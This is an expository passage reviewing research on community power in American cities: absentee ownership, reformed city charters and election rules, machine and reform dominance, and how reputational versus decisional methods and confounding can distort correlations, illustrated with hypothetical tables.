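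To isolate the effect of ownership, researchers would need to compare pairs of towns with equally dominant employers, one locally owned and the other not. A town like Wilmington, where DuPont had its headquarters, would be a better match for Savannah than a town of small workshops. Researchers could also compare towns of small independent shops with towns where outside chains own shops of the same size. If absentee ownership makes leadership more competitive, the towns with outside owners should have more competitive leadership in both comparisons.

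### Executives who stay out of local politics

Robert Schulze studied a small Midwestern industrial city he called Cibola. He found that only two of the 17 heads of its largest businesses were recognized as public leaders, and that the managers of absentee-owned firms were less active than local businessmen. The corporations left most public decisions to middle-class businessmen and professionals but could still veto proposals.

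Clelland repeated much of this research in Lansing, Michigan, a city about five times as large. Outside corporations were important there too. In a 1950–51 sample of wage earners, 60 percent worked for absentee-owned firms, and in 1954 General Motors alone had nearly half of the area's 29,394 manufacturing jobs. If outside ownership alone made business leaders withdraw, they should have withdrawn in Lansing.

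Clelland traced the offices that the heads of Lansing's largest firms had held since 1859 and found that their office-holding had declined markedly, but more slowly and less completely than in Cibola. Many of these executives were still among the city's recognized public leaders. Clelland also reconstructed how the city had settled several issues and found them among the most influential people involved. Executives of absentee-owned firms, public leaders and government officials seemed to agree about what the city needed.

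Clelland attributed the difference mainly to Lansing's greater independence and steadier growth. Cibola was 30 miles from a metropolis, and its population had more than doubled in under three years when a huge defense plant opened two miles outside the city limits. It lacked the kind of housing executives wanted, and they could easily live elsewhere. Lansing was 85 miles from Detroit, its main plants were in or near the city, and few of its top executives lived beyond the suburbs. Outside ownership had also arrived gradually there, starting in the late 1930s.

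The comparison fits neither explanation well. Lansing was larger than Cibola and, as a state capital next to a university, had a varied economy, yet its business leaders kept more of their influence, the opposite of what the size explanation predicts. Absentee firms employed most wage earners in both cities, so the share of jobs under outside ownership cannot explain the contrast either. Walton's broader idea of dependence on outside systems fits better, since Clelland judged Lansing to be the more independent city. But two cities with different histories cannot establish that idea, and Clelland added that Lansing had few controversial issues to bring opponents forward.

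Executives can also return after withdrawing. According to Clelland, executives in Bigtown took part in local politics less by choice than because nobody else was filling the gap. Lewis, in *Persistence and Change in Interorganizational Elite Networks*, restudied a small Midwestern community after twelve years and found that the number of organizations and leaders had more than doubled. A small, closely connected group still led the community, but its members had changed and more of them represented private business. Outside corporations had less local influence than other studies had suggested, although Lewis saw signs that it might grow.

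In larger cities, the withdrawal may have weakened civic organizations made up of the chief executives of the area's largest employers. *Corporate Citizenship and Urban Problem Solving* (Connolly, Wolman and colleagues, 2006) reports that these groups could quickly commit money and negotiating skill to a city's needs, but that economic change had reduced their capacity to do so. A city that loses such a group has a less powerful elite, but other groups do not necessarily become stronger.

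### Three outcomes behind one correlation

A correlation between absentee ownership and dispersed power could therefore come from at least three changes. Rivals may gain influence, the most powerful local position may become vacant, or control may move to a head office in another city. These changes can look similar in the data, as the example of an invented town shows.

The town decides four issues before an outside corporation buys its mill, with five major actors on each. The mill owner takes part in every issue, and the other four actors are different each time. After the sale, the new manager takes no part in local politics.

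| Situation | Major actors on each issue | Actor present on every issue | Distinct actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | 5 | the mill owner | 17 |
| After: a different new group joins on each issue | 5 | none | 20 |
| After: nobody takes the owner's place | 4 | none | 16 |
| After: head office decides and officials comply | 4 | none visible locally | 16 |

If researchers look only at overlap between issues, power seems to have dispersed in all three cases. Counting distinct actors identifies the case with new rivals but gives the other two the same score. Interviews with prominent residents may not help, because they can easily name a manager who sits on the hospital board but may know nothing about the vice-president in another state who approves the plant's budget.

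Evidence of new rivals would include proposals from groups that had not previously taken part, and victories over people who used to prevail. The groups' financial records would show whether Walton's mechanism was responsible. If a tenants' association began winning after a federal agency or a national union started to fund it, outside backing would be a plausible cause. City growth or better organization would be a more likely cause if the association's money came from local dues. Researchers would also need the date of each grant, since an association might attract funds because it was already winning.

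To tell whether the old owner's position is empty or head office has taken control, researchers could compare issues that affect the corporation, such as tax assessments, smoke rules and annexation, with issues that usually don't, such as library hours. If nobody has replaced the old owner, officials should sometimes raise the mill's assessment or tighten its smoke rules without consulting anyone at the company. If head office has control, decisions on taxes, smoke and annexation should keep favoring the corporation even though no manager speaks at the hearings.

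Decisions that favor the corporation are still ambiguous evidence of its influence, because residents may want low taxes on the mill for their own reasons. Stronger evidence would come from a change at head office that had nothing to do with the town. If a new chief executive dropped the corporation's objections to smoke controls at all its plants, and several towns that had postponed such rules passed them within a year, the timing would suggest that the corporation had been holding the rules back. Letters between officials and the company, or draft ordinances that officials abandoned before a vote, could confirm this. Matthew Crenson studied this kind of influence in his research on U.S. Steel in Gary, Indiana.

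These comparisons would be more informative if they included the dates when ownership changed. Most case studies describe a town at only one point in time, so they cannot show whether its leadership was already divided before the outside owner came. Researchers could follow the same issues in a town before and after a sale, and over the same period in a similar town whose main employer stayed locally owned. They would also have to score each issue separately, because an average can hide power over a few issues, such as the few decisions that Cibola's corporations could veto while leaving most others alone.

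## The view that parties and city charters decide

Population, industry and ownership help determine which groups exist in a city and what resources they have. On another view, how many of those groups can affect what the city does depends on the rules under which they compete and the strength of the opposition at elections. Two cities with the same population and employers can differ in the size of their councils, how they elect them, and whether the voters or the council choose the chief executive. If this view is right, a city can disperse power by rewriting its charter, which takes much less time than attracting new industries.

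Progressive reformers campaigned for the reformed charter in the early 20th century. Officials in many 19th-century cities had traded favors for votes, and the reformers wanted to weaken the party organizations, known as machines, that relied on this. Their stated goal was government for the good of the whole city. But Stucky (2003), who reviews research on the charter's effects in *Local Politics and Violent Crime in U.S. Cities*, notes that middle-class businessmen in the movement also wanted to limit the influence of working-class, poor and immigrant residents. Stucky adds that in the South, reform became almost synonymous with excluding Black residents from politics.

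### How a charter can narrow access

Aiken and Alford describe council members as brokers between a city's centers of power. Two groups can bargain or form a coalition through a member they both know, so a larger council gives them more points of contact. A larger council is also harder to control, because a majority takes eight votes on a fifteen-member council and only three on a five-member council.

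Ward elections give each neighborhood a council member who depends on its votes. Aiken and Alford think a member who represents the whole city is more like part of a board with citywide goals, and so less useful as a go-between. The method of election also affects who wins. Suppose an ethnic group makes up 30 percent of a city's voters and a majority in three of its ten equal wards, and that the group always votes one way and everyone else the other. Under ward elections, the group wins three of the ten seats. In at-large elections, the other 70 percent can outvote it for every seat, so it wins none.

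A party label on the ballot is a clue to what a candidate will do in office. Without labels, according to Stucky, voters rely more on name recognition, which favors candidates who can afford to advertise. Nonpartisan elections also reduce turnout and deprive poor and minority voters of a party organization that could mobilize them. Stucky describes the resulting advantage for white, middle-class and upper-class candidates as moderate.

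Residents can vote against an elected mayor, but to remove an appointed manager they have to persuade a majority of the council. Aiken and Alford add that mayors win office by representing many constituencies, while managers' professional training gives them less reason to act as a contact between those constituencies. They acknowledge that specialists in public administration had begun to describe managers as brokers too.

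Unreformed rules can also concentrate power. When fifteen ward members each want something for their own neighborhoods, passing anything takes eight votes, and a party boss who can reliably assemble them becomes the person everyone must deal with. Aiken and Alford count a party organization both as a center of power and as a channel between other centers. If it is the only channel, the other centers are in much the same position as the groups that had to work through Hunter's circle in Atlanta. An elected mayor can also gain a great deal of control, as Lee did in New Haven. *Alignment in Local Governments* (Warshaw 2026), a review of research on local elections, cites an argument in favor of at-large elections, which is that they may shift power from geographically concentrated interests toward the median voter, whose opinions are in the middle of the city's range.

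### Lineberry and Fowler's 200 cities

In *Reformism and Public Policies in American Cities*, an influential early test of reform, Lineberry and Fowler (1967) examined how city taxes and spending varied with the charter and with residents' social and economic characteristics. They randomly sampled 200 of the 309 American cities that had at least 50,000 people in 1960. Their reform index gives a city one point each for nonpartisan ballots, at-large elections, and government by either a manager or a commission. The commission plan is an older reform in which each elected commissioner runs a city department and the commissioners together act as the council.

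Aiken and Alford report the article's finding that reformed cities taxed and spent less. The article became famous for another finding, about how closely budgets followed the makeup of the population. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Lineberry and Fowler (1982) recall that they found it by chance as graduate students. They noticed that multiple correlations, which measure how well several characteristics together predict a quantity such as a city's spending, were consistently higher in unreformed cities than in reformed ones. One of the two researchers remarked that this was just what the reformers would have wanted.

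They concluded that reformed governments were less responsive to social and economic divisions among residents. According to Stucky, their explanation was that officials in unreformed cities had to satisfy local voters to stay in office.

A difference between two correlations can have other causes. If the unreformed cities range from New York to poor mill towns, while most reformed ones are similar middle-class suburbs, residents' characteristics will predict spending better among the unreformed cities even if every council behaves the same way. Lineberry and Fowler thought this explanation unlikely, because the characteristics did not vary much more in one group than in the other. But they note that their sample included New York and several other very large cities, which accounted for the particularly large differences in population between reformed and unreformed cities.

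Cities also differ in which services they pay for. If unreformed cities more often run their own welfare programs while reformed cities leave welfare to the county, spending will rise with poverty in the unreformed cities because poor residents qualify for benefits, whatever the council thinks of them. Lineberry and Fowler conceded that budget figures were rough indicators and that measures accounting for each city's responsibilities would probably have explained more of the variation.

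Later researchers disagreed about the effect of reform on budgets. According to Stucky, a widely cited 1980 study by David Morgan and John Pelissero found no difference in overall spending between reformed and unreformed cities. This contradicts the finding that reformed cities spend less, but it does not show whether reformed cities' budgets follow social divisions less closely, since two cities can spend the same total in different ways. Kenneth Wong argued in 1988 that reformed government might not affect spending on roads but could make a city less responsive to demands for public welfare. Laura Langbein and her co-authors argued in 1996 that ward councils favor projects that benefit particular neighborhoods, while at-large councils favor programs for the whole city.

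In 1982, after fifteen years of criticism, Lineberry and Fowler still held that the article "was right, even if sometimes for the wrong reasons". Even if the article was right, their test does not measure how concentrated power is. A machine boss who gives every ethnic neighborhood its share of city jobs produces a budget that closely follows social divisions, even though one person decides it.

### Charters and power scores

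Clark, who did have power scores for his cities, reported that reformed institutions were associated with concentrated power. He also argued that a city with dispersed power should get less done, because nobody coordinates its separate groups, unless "integrative mechanisms" bring them together. He counted reformed institutions among these mechanisms. Aiken and Alford object that the same institutions cannot both concentrate power and make up for the effects of dispersing it.

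Clark's two claims are compatible if reform only partly concentrates power. A large city may have so many organized groups that power stays fairly dispersed even under a manager, and the manager may still help those groups agree on where to build schools. The charter would then have reduced both the dispersal of power and the difficulties caused by the dispersal that remained. However, this explanation is hard to test. If a reformed city builds a lot of schools, Clark can credit either concentrated power or good coordination. Researchers could separate the two only with a measure of coordination that is not based on the charter, such as how often the city's agencies and major organizations plan projects together.

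Aiken's 31 case studies can also be used to compare power scores with charters, but the sample is very small for that comparison. The coder also learns about the charter from the same book that describes who holds power, and may be more likely to call a city's power structure pyramidal after reading that a professional manager runs it. That would produce a correlation between reform and concentrated power even if the charter had no effect.

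### Party labels without party competition

One group can dominate a city's elections whether or not the ballot carries party labels. Democrats won every mayoral election in Chicago from 1931 until at least 2006, according to Trounstine's *Dominant Regimes and the Demise of Urban Democracy* (2006). Most of those elections had party labels on the ballot, but voters seldom had much chance of changing who governed. In San Antonio, where elections were nonpartisan, a business and professional organization called the Good Government League filled 77 of the 81 council openings between 1955 and 1971.

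Party labels and electoral competition can have different effects. Stucky describes a 1975 study in which Susan Hansen found that local officials and voters agreed more about priorities where elections were competitive and more citizens took part. Competition and participation depended only partly on whether elections were partisan. *Why We Can't Have Nice Things (in American Cities)*, a 2025 draft book by de Benedictis-Kessner, gives ineffective competition and voters' lack of knowledge about local politics as two of the reasons voters fail to hold city governments accountable.

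Trounstine argues that machines and reformers acted in much the same way once they were secure in power. She studied elections from 1900 to 1990 in nine large cities. Machines had run five of them (Chicago, Kansas City, New Haven, New York and Philadelphia) and reformers had run the other four (Austin, Dallas, San Antonio and San Jose). She used histories of each city to identify periods of dominance, in which one organization or faction controlled nominations and election results for at least ten years.

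Machine and reform coalitions kept power in different ways. Machines made city employees campaign for them, enforced laws selectively, threw away or falsified ballots, and sometimes used violence to keep opponents from voting. Reformers formed groups to put up slates of candidates, bought news outlets, restricted who could vote or run for office, and annexed areas that would support them. They also introduced nonpartisan ballots, at-large elections and city managers. In Trounstine's account, the features in Lineberry and Fowler's index helped reform coalitions keep power.

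During dominance, the average margin of victory was nearly eight percentage points larger, after controlling for turnout, the number of candidates and whether an incumbent was running. An incumbent's chance of winning rose from 82 to 89 percent in the reform cities and from 67 to 78 percent in the machine cities. These results partly follow from the definition of dominance, since historians are unlikely to call an organization dominant if it keeps losing elections or winning them narrowly. Turnout and spending are better evidence because they were not part of the definition.

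Turnout among eligible voters was about four percentage points lower when a coalition was dominant, even after allowing for less competitive elections. Trounstine argues that secure coalitions stop trying to attract voters they don't need. To check this, she compared each coalition's core neighborhoods with those it neglected. In San Jose, the core neighborhoods were white and middle- or upper-class, and the neglected ones were poor and working-class. In Chicago, she compared working-class Irish and Eastern European wards with mainly Black ones.

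| City and year | Turnout in central areas | Turnout in neglected areas | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Jose, 1938 | 46% | 47% | −1 |
| San Jose, 1962 | 36% | 27% | 9 |
| Chicago, 1931 | 95% | 82% | 13 |
| Chicago, 1977 | 60% | 28% | 32 |

The figures are shares of registered voters. The gap widened in both cities, although Chicago's was already large in 1931. Trounstine had no reliable data on income or education within the cities, so poverty might explain part of the change. But it does not explain all of Chicago's pattern. Turnout averaged 57 percent of eligible voters in the Black wards organized by William Dawson, a boss allied with the machine, compared with a predicted 44 percent in other wards with the highest proportions of Black residents.

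To study spending, Trounstine added seven more cities and used budgets from 1940 to 1975. When one coalition dominated, the share of city budgets spent on roads, which developers and businesses wanted, was about 2.4 percentage points higher. The share spent on the coalition's main supporters, which she measured by payrolls in machine cities and sanitation in reform cities, was 3.3 points higher. The share spent on health and welfare was 6.4 points lower, but that difference shrank to about 3 points and was no longer statistically significant once she accounted for the similarity between a city's budgets from one period to the next.

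New Haven, Dahl's example of dispersed power, is one of the five machine cities. Trounstine's classification need not contradict his account, because one organization can control nominations for years while different people lead on redevelopment and the schools. Her measure identifies concentrated control of elections, which is narrower than what community power researchers meant by concentrated power. The extra spending on roads suggests that business leaders had influence under both machines and reformers, but it does not establish how many there were or whether they acted together.

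Trounstine's *Political Monopolies in American Cities* (2008) extends the argument, combining detailed histories of Chicago and San Jose with a century of data from more than 240 cities. She concludes that machines and reformers both biased the system in favor of incumbents, and that the residents they neglected eventually voted them out. In a related chapter, she estimates that a single coalition eliminated effective competition for several terms in about 30 percent of America's largest cities. If dominance often ends this way, a case study's power score may depend heavily on when the researcher visited.

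### What later tests of election rules found

Lineberry and Fowler had to infer residents' preferences from their social characteristics. Tausanovitch and Warshaw (2014), in *Representation in Municipal Government*, estimated preferences from opinion surveys. They used seven national surveys, with more than 275,000 respondents in all, and census data to estimate how liberal or conservative residents were in more than 1,600 cities and towns with populations above 20,000. They compared these estimates with four measures of policy: taxes per person, spending per person, the share of taxes that came from sales taxes, and a scale based on the policies that city officials reported in a 2010 survey.

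Cities with more liberal residents had more liberal policies. After adjusting for other differences, Tausanovitch and Warshaw found that the most liberal cities spent more than twice as much per person as the most conservative ones. They also tested whether five rules affected the strength of this relationship: an elected mayor, partisan elections, at-large elections, term limits, and letting residents put laws on the ballot. Across four measures of policy, only two of the 20 tests gave statistically significant results. If none of the rules mattered and the tests were independent, two or more would be significant by chance about a quarter of the time.

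They also weighted the cities so that those with and without each rule had the same average population, income, home values and political views. Cities with elected mayors and cities with managers had almost identical taxes and spending when their residents held the same opinions. Partisan ballots made no clear difference either.

These results seem to contradict Lineberry and Fowler, but the two studies are about fifty years apart. *Municipal Reform in Mayor-Council Cities* (2003) describes how patronage had largely disappeared since the middle of the 20th century and boss-mayors had become rare. A city with partisan ballots was therefore much less likely to have a machine in 2010, so comparing partisan and nonpartisan cities no longer meant comparing cities with and without machines. Lineberry and Fowler also used residents' income and ethnicity, which are an imperfect guide to the political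 opinions measured in the later study.

Power can be concentrated even where policy responds to opinion. If a small group of liberal businesspeople runs a liberal city, its policies may match residents' views even though few residents have any say. Tausanovitch and Warshaw also point out that people may choose to live in cities whose taxes and services they like. Politicians would then have a reason to keep those residents satisfied under any charter, and opinion and policy would correlate even with weak elections. Their measure also cannot show how close a city's policy is to what residents want, because a council that overreacts to small differences in opinion scores as more responsive than one that matches opinion exactly.

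Warshaw reviewed the research again in 2026 and included the timing of elections, which many cities hold separately from state and national ones. The table gives the main findings he reports.

| Comparison | Who holds office | How policy relates to residents' views |
|---|---|---|
| Ward and at-large elections | More Black and Hispanic members under ward elections | Some signs that at-large cities respond less, but not on every policy |
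| Partisan and nonpartisan ballots | More independents and more members of the locally weaker party under nonpartisan ballots | No difference found |
| Elected mayor and appointed manager | No findings reported | No difference in responsiveness; somewhat more conservative budgets under mayors |
| Elections held with national ones and separately | Small differences in party and ideology | Weaker relationship when elections are separate |

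The clearest effect is on who sits on the council. A ward system lets a group that lives mostly in one area elect its own candidate, as in the ten-ward example. However, Warshaw found little or no evidence that policies or officials' views then move closer to residents' views. Brian Schaffner, Jesse Rhodes and Raymond La Raja compared voters' and officials' ideology on a single scale and found that officials were generally closer to white and wealthier voters than to Black, Latino and poorer ones. They also found that neither ward elections nor partisan ballots made much difference to how well officials matched voters. A group that gains a member gains access to the council, but that member can still lose most of the votes there.

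The evidence on council size is mixed. *The Cabals of a Few or the Confusion of a Multitude* uses thirty years of changes in a federal grant program to examine what cities do with extra money. Cities with larger councils used more of it to add to their revenue and less to cut taxes. The paper treats this as a drawback of broader representation, because it moves policy away from what a single pivotal voter would choose. This fits the idea that more members bring more demands. But cities had control over the size of their councils, though not over the changes in grants, so those with large councils might have spent the money the same way with smaller ones.

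### Why cities have the charters they have

A city's charter depends on when the city grew up, which state it is in and who controlled it when it chose its institutions. Each of these could also affect how concentrated its power is, so later differences in power between reformed and unreformed cities can't simply be attributed to their charters. They could be if charters had been assigned at random, because the two groups would then have been similar on average in everything else.

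Older cities tended to have less reformed charters. Aiken and Alford's correlations between a city's age and features of its charter range from .41 for council size to .16 for ward elections, so age accounts for about 17 percent of the variation in the first and 3 percent in the second. These shares are small, but large enough to distort a comparison that ignores age. Aiken and Alford likened cities that developed in the same period to a generation of people with shared experiences. A city that grew up during the Progressive campaign may differ from an older one in its immigrants, technology and ideas about good government, as well as in its charter.

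State law also influences council size. Stone and Tucker's *Variation in Structural Home Rule* examined all 481 cities in California, where a city can either follow the general state law or write its own charter. The default under state law is a five-member council elected at large, with a manager. Of the 357 cities that followed the general law, 98 percent had a five-member council, compared with 65 percent of the 124 that had written charters. Only two cities founded after the Second World War had councils with more than five members. Comparing council sizes in California therefore largely means comparing cities that kept the default with a minority that changed it.

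The cities that wrote charters also tended to be larger. By Stone and Tucker's figures, about 65 percent of cities with more than 100,000 people had their own charter, compared with about 15 percent of those with fewer than 25,000. If power is more dispersed in cities with large councils, population may be the reason. Regression cannot easily separate the effects of council size and population, because few small cities in California have large councils.

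Groups that already hold power also have a say in the rules. Stone and Tucker suggest that businesses may oppose ward elections because at-large elections are easier to influence, and that politicians may prefer the system that elected them. In Trounstine's reform cities, coalitions adopted at-large elections and manager charters to stay in control. Because concentrated power came before the reformed charter in these cities, the two would be correlated even if the charter added nothing to the coalition's control. The issue still arises when cities revise their charters. A member of the charter review committee in Cambridge, Massachusetts, sent the committee two working papers on the historical tension between multiracial democracy and city-manager government (Cambridge Charter Review Committee, 2023).

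Researchers can avoid some of these problems by following cities that change their rules. A difference-in-differences study compares the change in those cities with the change over the same period in cities that kept the old rules. This removes the effect of fixed differences between the two groups, such as age or region. Justin de Benedictis-Kessner and Warshaw did this for cities and counties that moved their election dates. According to Warshaw, they found only small effects on which party or ideology won, although results matched presidential voting more closely when local and national elections were held at the same time. He says most research on local rules still compares different places at one time, and he calls for studies of cities that switch between ward and at-large elections or between partisan and nonpartisan ballots.

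Many California cities have switched from at-large to district elections to avoid the cost of a lawsuit. The state's Voting Rights Act lets residents sue a city that holds at-large elections if voting there divides along racial lines. This threat comes from outside the council, so these switches depend less on what local leaders want than most charter changes do. But the cities that face it are not a random sample, because they have racially divided voting and often a minority large enough to organize.

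Elections, officials' views and budgets would measure power only indirectly. To measure it directly, researchers could repeat interviews like Clark's before and after a city switches to ward elections. If ward elections disperse power, groups from the newly represented neighborhoods should begin to win on some issues. If the same few organizations keep prevailing, the switch has changed who holds office without dispersing power.

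## Whether the correlations survive a common method of measurement

Walton's evidence on ownership and parties came from case studies that measured power in different ways. Suppose that researchers who ask about reputations tend to report concentrated power, while those who trace decisions tend to report dispersed power. Any feature more common in the cities one group studied will then correlate with the power scores, even if it has no effect on who runs a city.

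Walton raised this problem in 1966. *Interdisciplinary Variations in the Perception of Power* (Dickens, Lacy and colleagues, 1976) summarizes his conclusion that, whatever a city's actual power structure, reputational techniques usually turn up a clique or elite, and questions about who made the crucial decisions usually turn up a dispersed pattern. James Curtis and John Petras returned to the issue in 1970, and in 1974 Michael Nelson published an article on whether secondary analyses of community power studies are valid.

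### How two accurate studies can disagree

Reputational researchers usually ask informants who has influence in general. Rice reports Aiken and Mott's objection that this question ignores specialization. An informant who names the president of the largest bank may be thinking only of bond issues. If the researcher also counts the banker as a leader on schools and zoning, the overlap in leaders between issues comes from the questionnaire. The sociologist Charles Bonjean added that the method can indicate a single ruling group where none exists.

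Tracing decisions tends to make power look dispersed, because every issue brings in people who care about little else, such as parents at a school hearing or shopkeepers on a street the city wants to widen, and each adds a name to the list of participants.

Suppose the same eight business leaders take part in all three of a town's major decisions, and each decision also involves six people who take part in no other. A reputational researcher who stops at ten names might list the eight leaders and two others, which looks like a ruling circle. A decisional researcher would list 26 people, 18 of whom appear only once. Both lists are accurate, but someone coding the studies might call the town pyramidal after reading one and coalitional after reading the other. According to Rice, Robert Presthus thought the labels were part of the problem, because sociologists had found something like a monopoly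 and called it elitism, while political scientists had found an oligopoly and given it the more flattering name of pluralism.

Researchers also began with different ideas of what power is. Dickens and colleagues contrast Max Weber's definition, the chance of getting one's way even against resistance, with Dahl's, in which one person gets another to do something he would not otherwise do. A reputation or a high office can indicate power in Weber's sense even if nobody uses that power, but Dahl's definition requires an event in which someone does. The sociologist Robert Lynd held that organized power exists in every society, whereas Polsby thought researchers should presume nothing about the structure of power in a community.

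Dickens and colleagues tested whether political scientists and sociologists differed in their views by scoring members of both professions on a scale from pluralism to elitism. The political scientists scored closer to the pluralist end than the sociologists did. This makes it more plausible that a researcher's discipline influences the findings. But the scale measured general views about American society, and a sociologist who thinks an elite runs the country could still accurately report that no elite runs Toledo.

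### How strong the link is between method and finding

The best available figure comes from Aiken's 1970 analysis of 57 community power studies. According to Dickens and colleagues, the correlation between using only the reputational method and finding a pyramidal power structure was .38. This choice of method therefore accounts for about 14 percent of the variation in findings (.38 squared) and does not explain most of the differences between studies. If the 57 studies were a random sample, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .13 to .58.

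Gilbert reported similar results in 1968. The same year, Clark and three co-authors concluded instead that neither discipline nor method was related to what the studies found.

A hypothetical set of 80 places, half small towns and half large cities, shows how a link of about this strength could mislead a secondary analysis. Researchers used the reputational method in 30 of the small towns and 10 of the large cities, and the decisional method in the rest. Whatever the size of the place, they found concentrated power in 70 percent of cases with the reputational method and 30 percent with the decisional method.

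| Places | Reputational studies | Of these, concentrated | Decisional studies | Of these, concentrated | All concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 small towns | 30 | 21 | 10 | 3 | 24 (60%) |
| 40 large cities | 10 | 7 | 30 | 9 | 16 (40%) |

In this example, small towns appear to have concentrated power much more often, although size makes no difference under either method. Method correlates .40 with the finding and .50 with size, and multiplying the two gives the false correlation of .20 between size and the finding.

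In a sample of 80, a correlation of .20 would fail the usual significance test, which requires about .22. The same correlation would pass in Gilbert's 166 communities if they had the same proportions, because the threshold there is about .15. Collecting more case studies therefore doesn't solve the problem, and it makes a false correlation look more secure.

Method can also hide a real effect. Suppose researchers had instead used the decisional method in 30 of the small towns and the reputational method in 30 of the large cities. Suppose also that power really is concentrated more often in small towns, and that the chances of a study reporting concentrated power are as follows.

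| Places | Chance under the reputational method | Chance under the decisional method | Expected number concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 small towns | 80% | 40% | 8 + 12 = 20 |
| 40 large cities | 60% | 20% | 18 + 2 = 20 |

Under either method, small towns are 20 percentage points more likely to score as concentrated, but the combined figures show no difference. Mixing the methods could therefore have hidden a link between power and size in Walton's surveys, which found no clear one.

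By contrast, differences in method could explain part of his finding about party competition. Rice names Baton Rouge, Ypsilanti, Seattle and Dallas as cities where researchers used the reputational approach after Hunter studied Atlanta. Three of these five cities (Atlanta, Baton Rouge and Dallas) were in the one-party South, while Dahl traced decisions in a city where two parties competed. If the wider collection of case studies followed this pattern, cities without party competition would score as more concentrated partly because researchers had more often studied them by reputation.

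Method is a good candidate for explaining weak correlations, but it could produce strong ones only if researchers' choice of method depended heavily on the kind of city they studied. If method and finding correlate at .38, method alone could produce a correlation of .28 between size and power only if size and method correlated at about .74. With equal numbers of small towns and large cities, reputational researchers would have to have covered about 87 percent of the small towns and only 13 percent of the large cities. If the correlation between method and finding were .58, the top of its plausible range, a split of about 74 to 26 would be enough.

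### Whether researchers chose methods to fit the city

A correlation between method and finding doesn't prove that either method is biased. Researchers who had heard that a few businessmen ran a town might have chosen Hunter's reputational method because it seemed to suit the place. Suppose that power is concentrated in 40 of 80 cities and that both methods always give the right answer. If researchers used the reputational method in 28 of the concentrated cities and 12 of the other 40, method and finding would again correlate at .40.

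This might help reconcile Clark's conclusion with Aiken's. If a city's features influenced both the researcher's choice of method and the result, the link between method and result would be weaker among similar cities. Adjusting for method would then be a mistake, because it would remove some of the real difference between cities.

Researchers can tell these explanations apart by using both methods in the same cities. If the reputational method found concentrated power in 28 of 40 cities and the decisional method found it in 12 of the same 40, at least 16 cities would have conflicting scores. If both methods were accurate and the correlation came entirely from the choice of cities, there would be no conflicts.

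Only a few places have had anything like this test, far too few to estimate how often the methods disagree. Blankenship's study of two small New York communities and Domhoff's account of Dallas both suggest that the methods agree. But Blankenship compared which leaders each method identified, and two methods can identify many of the same leaders and still produce different scores. In the invented town with eight business leaders, all eight would appear on both lists even though the scores differ.

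Rice also describes defenses of the reputational method. William D'Antonio and Eugene Erickson argued that its critics had not proved their case empirically, and that the technique seemed highly reliable. William Gamson, who studied 54 New England communities, argued that a reputation for influence is itself a resource, because it helps people persuade others. He thought the method measures something real and stable, although he accepted that this is reputation and not influence itself. But reliability only means that repeated measurements agree. Two reputational studies of a city could produce the same ten names and both exaggerate how many issues those people control.

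Another approach is a secondary analysis of studies that all used the same method. Aiken did this in his 1969 article, building his scale of dispersed power from communities where researchers had studied decisions. This removes the contrast between studies of reputations and studies of decisions, but the studies still differ in the issues and number of years they covered, and only 31 communities remain.

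Analysts could use Gilbert's larger collection to test the effect of size separately among the reputational and decisional studies. If the 166 communities divided evenly between the two methods, each group would have 83, and a correlation would have to reach about .22 to be significant.

### Clark's 51 cities

A study can avoid the problem by using the same questions in every city. In Clark's study, interviewers asked who had started each action, who supported and opposed it, and who prevailed. He called this an "ersatz decisional method" because it relies on informants' reports. Atlanta was one of the 51 cities, so its score is based on the same kind of evidence as Milwaukee's and Salt Lake City's. New Haven was not included.

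The study also avoids a problem with coded case studies, which take both a city's power score and its description from the same book. Clark took many of the cities' characteristics from the census, the federal housing department and the *Municipal Yearbook*. An interviewer who thought city managers were domineering could still have influenced a city's score, but not what these sources recorded about its population or charter.

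Clark found that power was more dispersed in larger cities, and Aiken and Alford describe his correlation between reform and concentrated power as high. Clark is also usually credited with finding more dispersed power in cities with varied economies, a result that contradicts Walton's surveys. Clark's study did not mix reputational and decisional methods, so these results are hard to attribute to differences between the two.

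Even when a study asks the same questions in every city, its errors can differ between cities. Suppose it interviews eight informants in a small city and eight in a large one, and eight actors matter on an issue in each. In the small city, every informant names those eight actors. In the large city, every informant names the eight that matter there, plus a minor group that the other informants have never heard of, so the combined list has 16 names. The large city then looks twice as dispersed because its informants know different parts of it.

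Counting only actors whom at least two informants name would bring both cities back to eight. The archived data would help researchers make that check because they include each informant's answers as well as the city totals. The error could also favor small cities, if informants there name individual businessmen while informants in large cities name only the chamber of commerce.

### Lyon's 39 communities

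Larry Lyon's 1972 thesis, *Community structure and leadership structure*, partly repeated Clark's study and another by Michael Grimes, Charles Bonjean and Robert Lineberry, using the original statistical procedures. It confirmed the main findings of both, including the link between size and decentralized leadership.

Lyon's best predictor was Lineberry and Fowler's index of reform. More reformed cities had less decentralized leadership, and this held across the dimensions of reform. Lyon concluded that community power researchers had perhaps overemphasized demographic and ecological features, such as a city's population and economy.

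The comparison was somewhat lopsided because the reform index was the only political feature in it, and the rest were demographic. The index did better than the demographic features, but another political feature, such as party competition, might have done better still. If a city's charter is a proxy for the strength of its parties, some of the apparent effect of reform may be due to party strength.

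The replication was also not entirely independent. Grimes sat on Lyon's thesis committee, and Lineberry had helped create both the reform index and one of the studies that Lyon was repeating. This is no reason to think the results are wrong, but the same findings from a separate group with its own measure of leadership would be stronger support.

Aiken and Alford also report a study by Robert Crain and Donald Rosenthal of issues ranging from school desegregation to fluoridation. It concluded that residents of high social and economic status had more power in relation to local government, which led to more controversy and more decentralized decisions. If middle-class cities were also more likely to adopt reformed charters, high status should have made power in reformed cities look more dispersed. Clark and Lyon found that it was more concentrated, so failing to adjust for status would have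 hidden part of the link between reform and concentrated power rather than created it.

### Splitting leadership into several dimensions

All these comparisons place cities on a single scale from concentrated to dispersed power. Bonjean argued in the 1960s that leadership varies in whether leaders hold public office, whether the public knows who they are, how many issues they influence, and whether they act together. A 1976 analysis by Grimes, Bonjean, Lyon and Lineberry also treated leadership as having several dimensions.

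A score that combines two measures can hide a relationship with only one of them. Suppose researchers average two unrelated measures, the number of issues that leaders influence and how closely the leaders cooperate. If population has a correlation of .40 with the first and none with the second, its correlation with the average is .40 divided by the square root of 2, or about .28. That would just reach significance in a sample of 51 cities but fall short in a sample of 39. Two research teams with samples of these sizes could then disagree about whether population matters, even though it is correlated only with the number of issues leaders influence.

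However, splitting the score makes a false positive more likely. Testing five features of a city against four dimensions of leadership takes 20 tests. If none of the features had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 64 percent chance of at least one result significant at the 5 percent level. A researcher who reports only the strongest of the 20 results could easily be reporting one that arose by chance.

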